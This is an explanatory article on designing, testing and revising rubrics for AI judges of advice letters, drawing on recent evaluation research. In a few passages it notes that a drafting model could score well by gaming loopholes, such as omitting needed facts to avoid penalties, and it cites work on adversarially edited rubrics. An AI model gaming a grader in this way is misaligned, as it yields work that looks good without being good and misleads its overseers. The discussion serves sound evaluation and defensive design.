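The sentence contains three requirements, and a letter can meet two of them and fail the other. A judge that has to give a single verdict must then decide whether two out of three is enough. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Xpertbench*, describe the rules they gave professionals who wrote criteria for 1,346 tasks in fields such as law and finance. Each criterion had to cover one requirement, be plainly true or false of the work, and name the content that the work should contain. Following the rule about single requirements, the charity splits its sentence:

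> 1. The reply says that the tenant will probably lose.
> 2. The reply gives one step to take today.
> 3. The reply offers a time to talk to an adviser.

Splitting the criterion into three parts loses the connection between them. The letter that kept the man awake told him the truth and gave him a step to take but didn't offer a phone call, so it now scores two out of three, even though the adviser objected to exactly that combination. A letter that offers a step and a phone call but hides the bad news gets the same score. To preserve the adviser's ruling, the charity has to add a rule that a letter failing any of the three parts goes to her.

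The judge also needs to know what makes a loss likely, which the adviser has learned from years of hearings. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, told the people writing their rubrics to put every necessary fact into the criterion itself. "Mentions the capital of Canada" becomes "Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa." Suppose the courts where the charity works almost always order tenants out once they owe six months' rent, unless they have a defence. The charity can then write:

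> Apply these criteria if the tenant owes at least six months' rent and mentions no defence, such as a faulty notice, serious disrepair or a dispute about the amount. If the email does not show how much the tenant owes, answer "cannot assess".

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) added a "cannot assess" verdict to their grading software because some work doesn't contain enough information to judge. The list of defences may include only those the adviser thought of that afternoon. If a tenant has a different one, the AI judge will still require the letter to tell him that he will probably lose. The rubric may also become outdated if the law changes.

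"Says so" could still cover anything from a blunt statement to a hint, so the charity describes three levels and gives an example of each.

| Level | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | States in plain words that the court will probably order the tenant to leave | "I'm sorry, but the court will probably order you to leave." |
| 1 | Says the case is weak without saying what the court will probably do | "Your case faces some difficulties." |
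| 0 | Leaves the subject out, or suggests that the tenant will probably stay | "Many tenants in your position reach an agreement." |

Level descriptions don't specify how generously a judge should use the scale. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, AI judges scored essays by English learners using written descriptions of five levels. Human raters had put 36.3% of the marks in the top two levels, but none of the five AI judges in the main comparison put more than 4.2% there. The human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria omitted, though the researchers treat this explanation as exploratory. Examples can convey some of what descriptions leave out, but a judge may match their wording instead of their meaning. If every level 2 example contains "probably", a letter that buries the word on its second page may pass.

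Finally, the charity states that a letter loses points for putting a percentage on the tenant's chances, blaming him for the arrears, or promising that the council will rehouse him. Such a list covers only mistakes that somebody has foreseen. It can also discourage useful detail, because each extra sentence is another chance to lose points. In Abdoli and colleagues' tests, a model called Muse Spark often gave the correct dialect term and then lost the credit by adding invented background. Those penalties were deserved, but a drafting system could also avoid penalties by leaving out information the tenant needs.

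### Knowledge that will not fit in a criterion

Making knowledge explicit works best when the knowledge is factual. Abdoli and colleagues had native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic write 103 questions with rubrics and grade AI models' answers. One question asked what Iraqis call the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar notes. The names come from the notes' red and green colours, and a criterion can state the names. Another criterion for the same question required authentic Iraqi dialect and natural phrasing. A native speaker recognises these at once, but nobody could list everything that makes an answer meet that criterion.

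Five AI models then graded the answers with the same rubrics. Their scores differed from the expert's by an average of 8.2 to 11.5 percentage points on questions about language, depending on the judge, and by 12.0 to 15.4 on questions about culture. Every judge did worse on culture, by between 1.83 and 4.78 points. Four of the five were too lenient overall, even though the experts wrote the penalty criteria after reading each answer, so the judges had descriptions of errors that an expert had already found.

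Abdoli and colleagues attribute the gap to criteria that depend on implicit cultural knowledge, but they compared types of question and did not measure explicit and implicit criteria separately. Only one expert graded each answer, so some of the gap may reflect that expert's taste. The charity's closest example of such a criterion is "it talks to her". The charity has turned part of this into a checkable criterion about using the tenant's own facts, and it should expect the AI judge to be least reliable on the part that is still implicit.

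### When a term has more than one reading

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term *ambiguity collapse* for cases in which a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate readings without the discussion people would normally have about its meaning. The word "lose" in the charity's criterion is an example. To a solicitor, a tenant loses when the court makes an order against him, but if the court lets him stay while he pays off the debt, he may feel that he has won. A letter containing "You can probably stay if you keep up the payments" would therefore fail under the solicitor's meaning and pass under the tenant's. The charity would see only the verdict, not which meaning the judge had used. Its level descriptions resolve this ambiguity because they refer to leaving, but they don't specify what counts as "plain words".

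Courts have had the same problem. In an American insurance dispute that turned on whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping", Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. ChatGPT's answer was an unqualified yes, but other prompts produced the opposite answer. A court would normally compare the possible meanings and publish its reasons, which the losing side could challenge. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that making models consistent would not remove this concern. They cite an experiment in which several models applied principles written by Anthropic and disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what would benefit humanity. Even if the models had all agreed, they would still have determined what the principles meant, and this would have been harder to notice.

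One remedy they describe is to have a model apply several paraphrases of the same policy and send the case to a person when the verdicts differ. The charity could try "will probably lose", "will probably have to leave" and "has a weak case". This won't catch a misreading that the model repeats with every paraphrase. They also suggest, more speculatively, asking the model to compare a new case with earlier decisions, as a common-law court does. The charity could ask whether a draft is more like a letter the adviser sent or one she rewrote, and why.

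### Criteria written by 262 physicians

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, shows how experts can write criteria at scale. For 5,000 conversations about health, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Most apply to a single conversation, so a physician could name the exact symptom or drug that an answer should mention. Another 34, called consensus criteria, apply across many conversations and cover matters such as telling someone to seek emergency care. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade Google's AI-written search summaries. Of the 41,180 criteria it applied, 85% were each specific to a single conversation and 30% described content to avoid. The median summary had 12 criteria.

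OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 graded responses one criterion at a time. To check its grading, physicians made 60,896 judgments of whether responses met the consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 achieved a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians and agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a grader raises false alarms or misses cases. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer verdict counts equally. Since 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met", a grader that marked everything as met would have a macro F1 of about 0.44.

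This check covered only the 34 consensus criteria, not the tens of thousands written for single conversations, which may be easier to apply because they are more specific. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.826 for its own AI judge on a different, Chinese-language medical benchmark.

Borgohain and Mariathas studied why physicians disagreed with one another in 22.5% of cases. The criterion being applied accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, and value-laden wording explained about 1%. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, but this explained only about 3% of the variation. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. Most of the variation was specific to the case.

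These results suggest that polishing a criterion's wording helps only up to a point. The charity may gain as much by giving the AI judge the tenant's full email and court papers along with the draft. But all 34 criteria came from one carefully run project, so the results don't show that careless wording is harmless.

### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement can make a judge look better than it is when most work passes. Suppose the adviser and the AI judge each grade the same 100 letters.

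| | Adviser passes | Adviser fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge passes | 80 | 8 |
| AI judge fails | 6 | 6 |

They agree on 86 letters. But the adviser passed 86 and the judge 88, so they would often agree even if the judge had handed out its passes at random. The expected agreement is 0.86 × 0.88 for passes plus 0.14 × 0.12 for fails, or 0.774. Cohen's *kappa* is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

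κ = (0.86 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) = 0.38

A judge that passed every letter would also agree with the adviser 86% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

The physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases, but if each gives a "met" verdict 77% of the time, they would agree in 64.6% of cases by chance alone (0.77² + 0.23²). If we treat every case as if two physicians had judged it, the same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.36. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two AI models judge research reports, the models agreed on 78.5% of the criteria, but kappa was 0.53 because their verdicts were more evenly divided.

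Kappa has faults too. It can be low when nearly all the work passes, even if the judge makes few mistakes, and it doesn't show whether the mistakes are lenient or harsh. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that AI essay graders differed greatly in severity, which the usual agreement statistics do not reveal. For the charity, the most important number in the table is the 8 letters that the judge let through, out of the 14 the adviser would have stopped.

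### Eight faults in rubrics

A low kappa doesn't show whether the judge or the rubric is at fault. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways in which rubrics fail. Three experts annotated 85 rubrics from five collections, covering subjects from creative writing to research reports. They revised their categories until they found no new kinds of fault, and ended with eight faults in three groups. The table gives the share of human-written and AI-written rubrics with each fault.

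| Group | Fault | Meaning | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Subjective | Uses words such as "clear" without anchoring them | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Reliability | Non-atomic | Bundles several requirements into one item | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Reliability | Ungrounded | Asks for a check without supplying the answer or a way to find it | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Content validity | Misaligned or rigid | Grades the wrong thing, or is needlessly strict | 63.2% | 20.0% |
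| Content validity | Missing criteria | Omits an expected requirement | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Consequential validity | Hackable | Allows a top score without better work | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| Consequential validity | Low signal | Gives similar scores to work of different quality | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Consequential validity | Redundant | Counts the same requirement twice | 26.3% | 23.3% |

The annotators agreed on 87% of labels, with an average kappa of 0.64. People tended to write rubrics that were too strict, while models tended to write vague ones. The percentages appear to come from small samples, as they are all consistent with 19 human-written and 30 AI-written rubrics. A few rubrics could therefore change the smaller differences.

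The evidence that these faults lead to wrong verdicts is only modest. In two of the AI-written collections, rubrics averaged 3.66 faults where the judge disagreed with human preferences and 3.15 where it agreed. The correlation was 0.16. A simple count may understate the problem, because one missing criterion can matter more than three vague adjectives.

Qi and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to find the faults. Its best result was an F1 of 0.86 for subjective wording, but if that fault was as common in the test set as in the table, calling every rubric subjective would have scored about 0.85. Its F1 for hackable rubrics was zero. The charity can use a model to suggest faults, but a person should look for ways a bad letter could score well. Under the rewritten criterion, for example, a draft could earn credit by offering a call at a time when no adviser is free. Such loopholes matter more when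 developers train a model on the scores.

### Training people and calibrating models

Organisations that use human graders seldom rely on the rubric alone. *Teaching raters to see* describes *frame-of-reference training*, in which raters study examples of different levels of work, rate practice cases, receive feedback and discuss their reasons. The aim is for everyone to use the scale in the same way. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of people who rated search dogs, found that a written list of benchmarks was not enough for some raters.

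There is good evidence that this training works. A 1994 meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt found that it improved rating accuracy by an average of 0.83 standard deviations. An updated meta-analysis by Roch, Woehr and colleagues, *Rater Training Revisited* (2012), put the effect at 0.50, which means the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained ones. Training people to observe and record behaviour also helps. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* cites an effect of 0.77 on rating accuracy from the 1994 analysis, though few studies had tested it. Longer training may not add much. *Rater Training in Medical Education* describes a trial with 44 surgeons in which accuracy was 88% after a full session and 80% after a shortened one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

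The nearest equivalent for an AI judge is to put graded examples in its prompt. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this on 819 decisions about students' chemistry answers. Five examples raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 decisions but introducing errors in 32 others. The researchers balanced the examples between "met" and "not met" so that the judge wouldn't infer that most work passes.

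Other results are also mixed. In a test of only 44 cases, *Who judges the judges?* (2026) found that five examples per criterion raised agreement for three of four small models, by 5.1 to 11.8 percentage points. The fourth showed no net gain, because its agreement rose by 43.7 points on one criterion and fell by 30 on another. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) gave older models human-written rubrics and found that examples helped slightly with dialogue but inconsistently with summaries. The models' scores correlated with human scores at about 0.8 to 0.9 for dialogue and below 0.3 for summaries of biomedical papers. Examples can show a judge what meets a criterion, but they can't supply medical or legal knowledge that it lacks.

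These gains can't be compared directly with the effects of training people, because one set of studies measures differences between raters and the other measures changes in a single judge's verdicts. Human raters also practise and learn what they got wrong and why, whereas a model usually just receives finished examples. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) restores some of that feedback. Two people with surgical knowledge scored 30 items without seeing the model's scores. When both independently gave the same score and it differed from the model's, the item became a new example in the rubric. The charity could do this with the adviser and the solicitor, but it would need to repeat the exercise whenever the provider changes the model, which can happen without notice (*LLM Judges as Raters*).

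### How specific to be

The best argument for specific criteria is that they leave less to the judge's own knowledge. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 490 pairs of medical answers, each with one correct answer and one containing a plausible falsehood. With a generic rubric, success at telling the two apart depended heavily on which model did the grading. Detailed rubrics narrowed the gap between models, and most of the benefit came from criteria that named facts to check. When the researchers removed those criteria, success on the hardest pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662 (0.5 is chance). The share of tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%.

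Farrow and colleagues also found the main weakness of specific criteria, which is that they often miss errors they don't explicitly check for. The researchers inserted single errors into answers to questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, without consulting the rubrics. The scores often stayed the same, in one case after a dose was made a hundred times too high. Clinicians reviewed a sample, and in 80.3% of the reviews they judged that the error would change a diagnosis or treatment. The rubrics detected errors best when they explicitly checked the altered fact. Adding criteria for known types of error helped, but someone had to name those types beforehand, and the added criteria also led to objections to some of the original answers.

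Lawyers have long argued over a similar choice. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow distinguished rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, from legal standards, such as a ban on "excessive" speed. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a legal standard requires afterwards. Rules take more work to write but less to follow and enforce, so they are worth writing for situations that arise often. Kaplow also pointed out that a complicated rule can allow for many circumstances. By this reasoning, the charity should write a precise criterion for court deadlines, which come up every week, and leave a rare dispute over a houseboat to general wording and the adviser.

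This argument changes with AI judges, because a model can apply "honest about prospects" to a thousand letters almost as easily as it can look for a date. But an AI judge's reading of "honest" creates no precedent unless the charity records and reviews it, whereas a court that interprets "excessive" gives public reasons that later courts can follow. Some legal scholars also defend a degree of vagueness. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite Seana Shiffrin's argument that it keeps people attentive, as when drivers slow down on streets with few markings. There is little reason to expect vagueness to have the same effect on a model. In the tests with conflicting criteria, leaving the trade-off unspecified led GPT-6.1-sol to name more winners rather than defer more often.

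The education researcher D. Royce Sadler doubted that preset criteria could ever be adequate for complex work. In *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009), he observed that teachers see work that is excellent as a whole but unremarkable on the listed criteria, and work that scores well but disappoints. Any list leaves some criteria out, and a grader may notice that one of them matters only when a particular piece of work brings it to mind. He preferred that graders judge the whole first, then explain their judgment using whichever criteria were relevant. This suits the adviser, who knows which letter is better before she knows why. It is harder to recommend for an AI judge, because the model would choose the unlisted criteria and the charity would have no fixed standard to check its judgments against.

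OpenAI has recently moved away from detailed instructions in a related setting, its Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) describes how the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI retired much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover, but it kept firm boundaries and human oversight.

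That reasoning applies best to a model that must respond to requests nobody can predict. The charity's judge does a narrower job, and the charity has to be able to explain why a letter failed. Still, no list of criteria will cover every letter, so the rubric should include a general question such as "Could anything else in this letter harm the tenant?" If the judge answers "yes", the letter should go to the adviser instead of getting a lower score. Once she has ruled the same way on several similar letters, the charity will have enough examples to write a specific criterion.

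## Testing and revising criteria before handing over the judgment

The rubric now ends with a general question that will turn up new criteria once the judge starts work. The charity would do better to find most of them beforehand, when a gap wastes only the adviser's time. It can't find them by thinking harder about the list, because people revise their criteria when they start grading.

### Criteria that change during grading

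Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks on a language model's output. EvalGen suggests criteria, which the user can edit. A model then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, some as code and some as instructions to an AI judge. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs good or bad, and the tool keeps the candidates that best match those marks.

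Nine people who built products with language models tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes, thinking aloud. Their task was to check the work of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and described each one in a sentence. Its instructions excluded hashtags. Seven participants settled on criteria before grading anything, and two graded some outputs first.

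Several participants wanted to add criteria for kinds of bad output they hadn't thought of. Others kept a criterion but changed its meaning. Two began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another had to decide whether the model broke the rule about hashtags when it sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

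Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading. Trying to be consistent can make this worse. One participant twice failed an output just to match earlier grades, so the tool was learning from grades the participant no longer believed in. When asked at the end whether the checks matched their grades, the nine participants gave answers that ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale and averaged 3.8.

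The study was too short to show whether the criteria would eventually settle. Shankar and colleagues doubt they would, because the criteria depended on the outputs, and a new model would make new mistakes. In a separate test, they showed that having a person choose the criteria can help. For AI-written product descriptions, four checks built on criteria the researchers chose caught 73% of the bad outputs, while nine checks from a fully automatic system caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good ones, though, and on summaries of medical calls the two methods caught the same third of the bad outputs.

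### What experts, users and models put on the list

Another study from 2024, later published as *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), compared the criteria people wrote before and after seeing any outputs. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay people who had used a dietitian or a tutor. Each read three requests that someone might send to a chatbot and wrote criteria for a good answer, then read three AI answers to each request and revised or added to their criteria. Five language models did the same.

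The three sources wrote different criteria. For a request about losing weight, one dietitian wanted the answer to leave out specific diets such as ketogenic or intermittent fasting. A lay person asked for examples of high-protein, low-sugar foods. A model wrote that the response should advise against "any potentially harmful or unsustainable diet plans", which is similar to the dietitian's criterion but leaves the AI judge to decide which diets are harmful.

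Reading the answers changed what the experts wrote about. Beforehand, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the client follow-up questions and none about whether the answer was easy to understand. Afterwards, they added 0.6 about follow-up questions and 4.2 about ease of understanding. Some of the new criteria corrected mistakes, as when a dietitian excluded the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended both. The models' criteria mostly required what the answers already contained. One model required the answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, a term that a dietitian had asked it not to use.

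People's and models' criteria also became more alike in the second round, since they all wrote about features that the answers happened to have, such as clear headings or an encouraging tone. Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether they had observed criteria drift or something closer to overfitting, in which a standard fits the examples at hand too closely to work on others. They can't tell which, because the study had no group that kept thinking in the second session without seeing any answers, and such a group might also have produced new criteria. They also didn't test whether either list made a judge more accurate.

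### Uncovering a standard or changing it

Suppose the adviser grades 50 AI drafts and then adds a criterion that a letter should not retell the tenant's whole story before answering her question. The adviser may always have disliked this and never had a reason to mention it, or she may have come to dislike it from reading 50 long-winded drafts.

Her past verdicts can help show whether she has always held the standard. If she has, she should have marked down old letters more often when they retold the story than when similar letters didn't. If she didn't, the criterion is probably new. But a busy volunteer rarely retells anything, so the files may contain too few such letters to tell.

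An experiment would give better evidence of whether reading drafts uncovers a standard or changes it. The charity could divide its volunteers at random, have some read 20 blunt drafts and others 20 gentle ones, then ask everyone to grade the same 20 new letters. If reading drafts only uncovers a standard, the groups may list different criteria but should grade the new letters alike. If it changes the standard, their grades should differ according to what they read. Another group should grade the same letters twice with no drafts in between, because people grade inconsistently anyway. Eight volunteers are too few for this, but a large employer or an exam board could do it.

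The closest published test is *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), in which 63 researchers at Duke University rated seven research ideas in their own fields, then a second set of seven about three weeks later. An AI system had produced six of the ideas in each set. The seventh came from a published paper and was the same both times. The researchers weren't told it would be repeated.

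The two ratings of the repeated idea agreed only moderately, at 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. The second rating was on average 0.44 points higher out of 10, a difference that chance could explain. One person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before Zhang and colleagues could be confident that the person's opinion had changed. Yet the weights that the researchers gave to eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, did not change significantly. The result looks more like ordinary inconsistency around stable priorities than the drift that Zhang and colleagues describe.

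This favours the view that people already hold a standard, at least over a few weeks. But the researchers rated the ideas on eight qualities the study chose, so they couldn't add their own. Adding criteria was one of the two kinds of drift seen with EvalGen. Everyone also saw AI-written ideas in both rounds, so the study had no comparison group that didn't see them.

A change of standard isn't always an improvement. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes people who evaluated chatbot answers over two rounds. They became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate, and they kept confusing one criterion with another, such as correctness with depth.

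The charity's next step depends on which explanation is right. If the adviser has uncovered something she always wanted, the charity should add it to the criteria and regrade the earlier letters. If the drafts have changed her mind, she should decide whether she approves of the change. The participants who went from requiring all proper nouns to requiring most of them may have corrected a rule that was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could do. Similarly, an adviser who reads only AI drafts for six months could come to accept a vague letter as normal.

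Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs, then review the outputs. One EvalGen participant thought everybody should have to look at 20 examples first. The charity can follow both suggestions if the adviser writes and dates a short list of criteria, then grades 20 letters that include both volunteers' work and AI drafts. When she adds or changes a criterion, she can note beside it which letter prompted the change.

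Criteria collected this way still have to be turned into a scoring rule. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which describes a tool called Attune, points out that a scorer has to know what work with the same score has in common and what separates it from work with other scores. The rules must also cover every case. A judge given a list of things the adviser noticed in bad letters won't know from it how a 3 differs from a 4.

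### Asking experts about each criterion

The cheapest test is to ask people who know the work whether each criterion belongs in the rubric. The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple measure for this in *A Quantitative Approach to Content Validity* (1975). Each expert on a panel rates an item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If N is the number of experts and n is the number who answer "essential", the *content validity ratio* is

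CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

It is 1 if everyone says "essential", 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does. The charity's eight volunteers might vote like this:

| Proposed criterion | "Essential" votes | Content validity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The first paragraph gives any deadline and the action | 8 | (8 − 4)/4 = 1.00 |
| The reply warns the tenant before a step she can't undo | 7 | (7 − 4)/4 = 0.75 |
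| The reply uses the tenant's own facts | 6 | (6 − 4)/4 = 0.50 |
| The reply deals with later problems | 4 | (4 − 4)/4 = 0.00 |
| The reply thanks the tenant for writing | 1 | (1 − 4)/4 = −0.75 |

Lawshe set a minimum of 0.75 for a panel of eight, to guard against agreement by chance. If each volunteer had tossed a coin, the probability of seven or more saying "essential" would have been 9/256, or 3.5%, and the probability of six or more would have been 37/256, or 14.5%.

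Under that rule, the charity would delete the criterion about the tenant's own facts, which was the most useful thing it got from the adviser's remark that a good letter "talks to her". The charity should instead treat a low ratio as a reason to ask questions. The volunteers split evenly over the criterion about later problems because the answer depends on the tenant. If the charity rewrote that criterion to apply only to tenants with a hearing date, all eight might call it essential.

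The ratio also can't reveal a missing criterion, because the panel votes only on the criteria it is given. A tool in *iRULER* has the same limit. It grades a draft rubric against a "rubric-of-rubrics", a list of what makes a rubric good. In an experiment with 36 people, this feedback improved the rubrics they wrote, but a rubric can be clear and well organised and still describe the wrong letter.

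### Comparing scores with whole letters

To find what the rubric omits, the charity needs judgments made without it. The adviser could rank 12 letters from best to worst without looking at their scores. Nobody should have used these letters when writing the criteria, since a rubric will fit the cases it came from.

Twelve letters make 66 pairs. If the rubric's scores put 54 of those pairs in the same order as her ranking, the agreement is 82%, compared with about half for random scores. The other 12 pairs are more informative. Suppose eight of them involve one letter, which she ranked second but which came tenth under the rubric. The letter tells a tenant in three lines that the charity can't take her case and gives her the direct number of a law centre that can. It lost points for not offering a time to talk to an adviser. The charity can now write an exception for referrals, but it will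 need fresh letters for the next test because this letter was used to revise the rubric.

Bansal and colleagues would use their rubric for reworded search questions to train a model only after checking it against experts' grades, but they report no figure for how well it did. The judge's instructions also included examples from the 100 graded ones used in the test, so the judge may have had an unfair advantage.

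Their later results are encouraging. A search system placed a document containing the answer among its top three results for 71.9% of the original questions. When a model trained on a simple hit-or-miss reward reworded the questions, the figure fell to 68.0%. A more finely graded reward without the rubric left it at 71.9%, and adding the rubric raised it to 74.0%. Two AI judges not used in training also gave slightly higher marks to the resulting answers. But the team trained no model on a rubric that had failed or skipped the test, so these figures support using the rubric but don't show whether testing it first helped.

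*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, warns that agreement among models is not enough, so comparing the AI judge only with another AI judge to save the adviser's time is risky. Models that check one another can become more consistent while moving away from human judgment, and a shared preference for fluent writing over accurate writing can grow stronger at each step.

### Bad letters that score well

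The 12 letters came from people and systems that were trying to write well. A rubric can rank all of them correctly and still give full marks to a letter that no volunteer would have sent. The charity should therefore try to write some. For a tenant who has received court papers, someone might produce this:

> The court needs your reply by the 14th, so fill in the attached form today and hand it to your landlord. You told us he has refused to fix the boiler since March, so write that in box 5. I'm free to talk at 2 pm on Thursday if you get stuck.

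The letter gives the date and the action in its first paragraph, uses the tenant's own facts, and offers a time to talk. But it could lose her the case, because the form has to go to the court. A general item on legal accuracy might catch this, but only if the judge checks the form's destination against the correct one. The charity could add, "If the tenant must return a form, the reply gives the destination shown on the court papers."

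Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automated this approach for rubrics that a language model writes. One AI agent writes an answer that should pass every criterion despite a serious defect. A second model scores the answer to see whether it gets full marks, and a third confirms that the defect is real and makes the answer much worse. Another agent then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing agent finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The system repeats this process for up to seven rounds, stopping early after three in a row without an accepted change.

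Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers in which one answer was known to be better. On average, the better answer scored higher in 77.1% of pairs with the repaired rubrics, compared with 70.1% with rubrics that a model had written in one attempt and 74.0% with the best competing method. Longer rubrics don't explain the improvement, since the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66 on one group of tests. The researchers also trained three models on rubric scores, and their method gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

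Repairs worked less well when the attacking agent only described a possible defect instead of writing out a bad answer. Average accuracy was then 71.7%, and on one set of difficult conversations it was 69.1%, below the 74.7% for unrepaired rubrics. Yang and colleagues suggest that repairs for unconfirmed defects can penalise good answers. The charity could make the same mistake by requiring every letter to give the court's postal address, which would fail a sound letter that sends the tenant to the court's online form. It should test each new criterion on some good letters as well as on the bad one that prompted it.

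In Yang and colleagues' system, AI agents also decide what counts as a defect, so a fault they can't recognise will remain after every round. The charity can use a model to produce many bad letters, but the adviser or the solicitor should confirm that they are bad.

### When to keep the judgment

Tests are of little use if the charity always finds a reason to go ahead afterwards. Bansal and colleagues' condition for using their rubric also works in reverse, as a rule for when not to delegate. The charity should write its own rule before it sees any results:

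> We will not hand over the judging of a kind of letter if our experts still disagree about what a good one looks like, if nobody here can check the judge's verdicts, or if the judge passed a dangerous letter in the latest test. We need at least 60 dangerous letters of that kind to run the test.

The test uses 60 dangerous letters because a judge that passes one in 20, with independent mistakes, would have only about a 5% chance of stopping them all (0.95⁶⁰). With ten letters, it would have a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰). A perfect result on 60 is therefore fairly good evidence that the judge's true error rate is below one in 20.

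Sixty dangerous drafts is a lot for a small charity to collect. If it sends 30 replies a week and one draft in 20 is dangerous, it will see about 1.5 a week and need 40 weeks, or longer if it tests each kind of letter separately. It can write some itself, though invented mistakes may be easier to catch than real ones. Until it has enough, the adviser reads every draft and can use the judge's comments as a second opinion.

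Letters about court deadlines would probably be the first to qualify for AI judging. Translations that the adviser can't read would not qualify, because she couldn't tell whether the AI judge was right. Letters giving bad news to tenants with no defence would not qualify until the volunteers and the adviser had applied her ruling to enough new cases to show that they agreed about it. Szymanski and colleagues noticed that their participants sometimes left a criterion broad on purpose, to mark a point that people needed to discuss. A charity that finds such a criterion in its rubric should let its staff judge it instead of tightening the wording until a model can apply it.

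### Edits that pass a test and do harm elsewhere

The charity may change the rubric after any of these tests, and a change can do damage that the original test doesn't detect. *When Rubrics Backfire*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, calls this *rubric-induced preference drift*. Natural-looking edits to a rubric kept a judge's accuracy steady on the validation tasks but cut it by up to 27.9% on other tasks. Another model trained on the judge's verdicts picked up the bias.

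The largest figure is a worst case, because *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it came from a deliberate search for harmful edits to a rubric about harmlessness. The largest loss for helpfulness was 9.5 percentage points. Ordinary editing to improve validation results changed the main judge's accuracy on other tasks by between −4.7 and +2.4 points. Someone editing in good faith is therefore unlikely to ruin a rubric by accident, but could easily reduce the judge's accuracy by a few points without knowing it.

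An overall score can hide such a loss even within one test. Suppose the charity tries a shorter rubric on 100 letters. The judge corrects six of its earlier mistakes but makes five new ones, so accuracy rises by one point. If all five new mistakes are on letters to tenants facing eviction that week, the edit has made the judge worse where it matters most. The charity should look at every verdict that changes, and its test letters should include every kind the judge will handle, even those the edit wasn't meant to affect.

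Some verdicts change for reasons unrelated to the edit. *Beyond Drift*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that an AI evaluator may contradict itself when it judges the same sample twice. It attributes this to free-form reasoning, in which the model's unstated criteria shift from one run to the next. The proposed method generates many possible questions about the work, keeps those that should provide the most information, and has the model score the work with that set. This improved consistency and agreement with people on six benchmarks, and did better than a fixed questionnaire. Before attributing changed verdicts to an edit, the charity should run the old rubric twice and count how many verdicts change without any edit.

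### New settings and changing work

If a tenants' charity in another city asked for a copy of the finished rubric, it would have reason to be careful with it. In the hospital study of Smith and Kendall's anchored scales, supervisors using the borrowed scales agreed slightly more than with the simpler format, but they rated more leniently and were worse at telling nurses apart. *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* suggests two reasons: the supervisors had not helped develop the scales, and some of the anchors may not have suited their hospitals.

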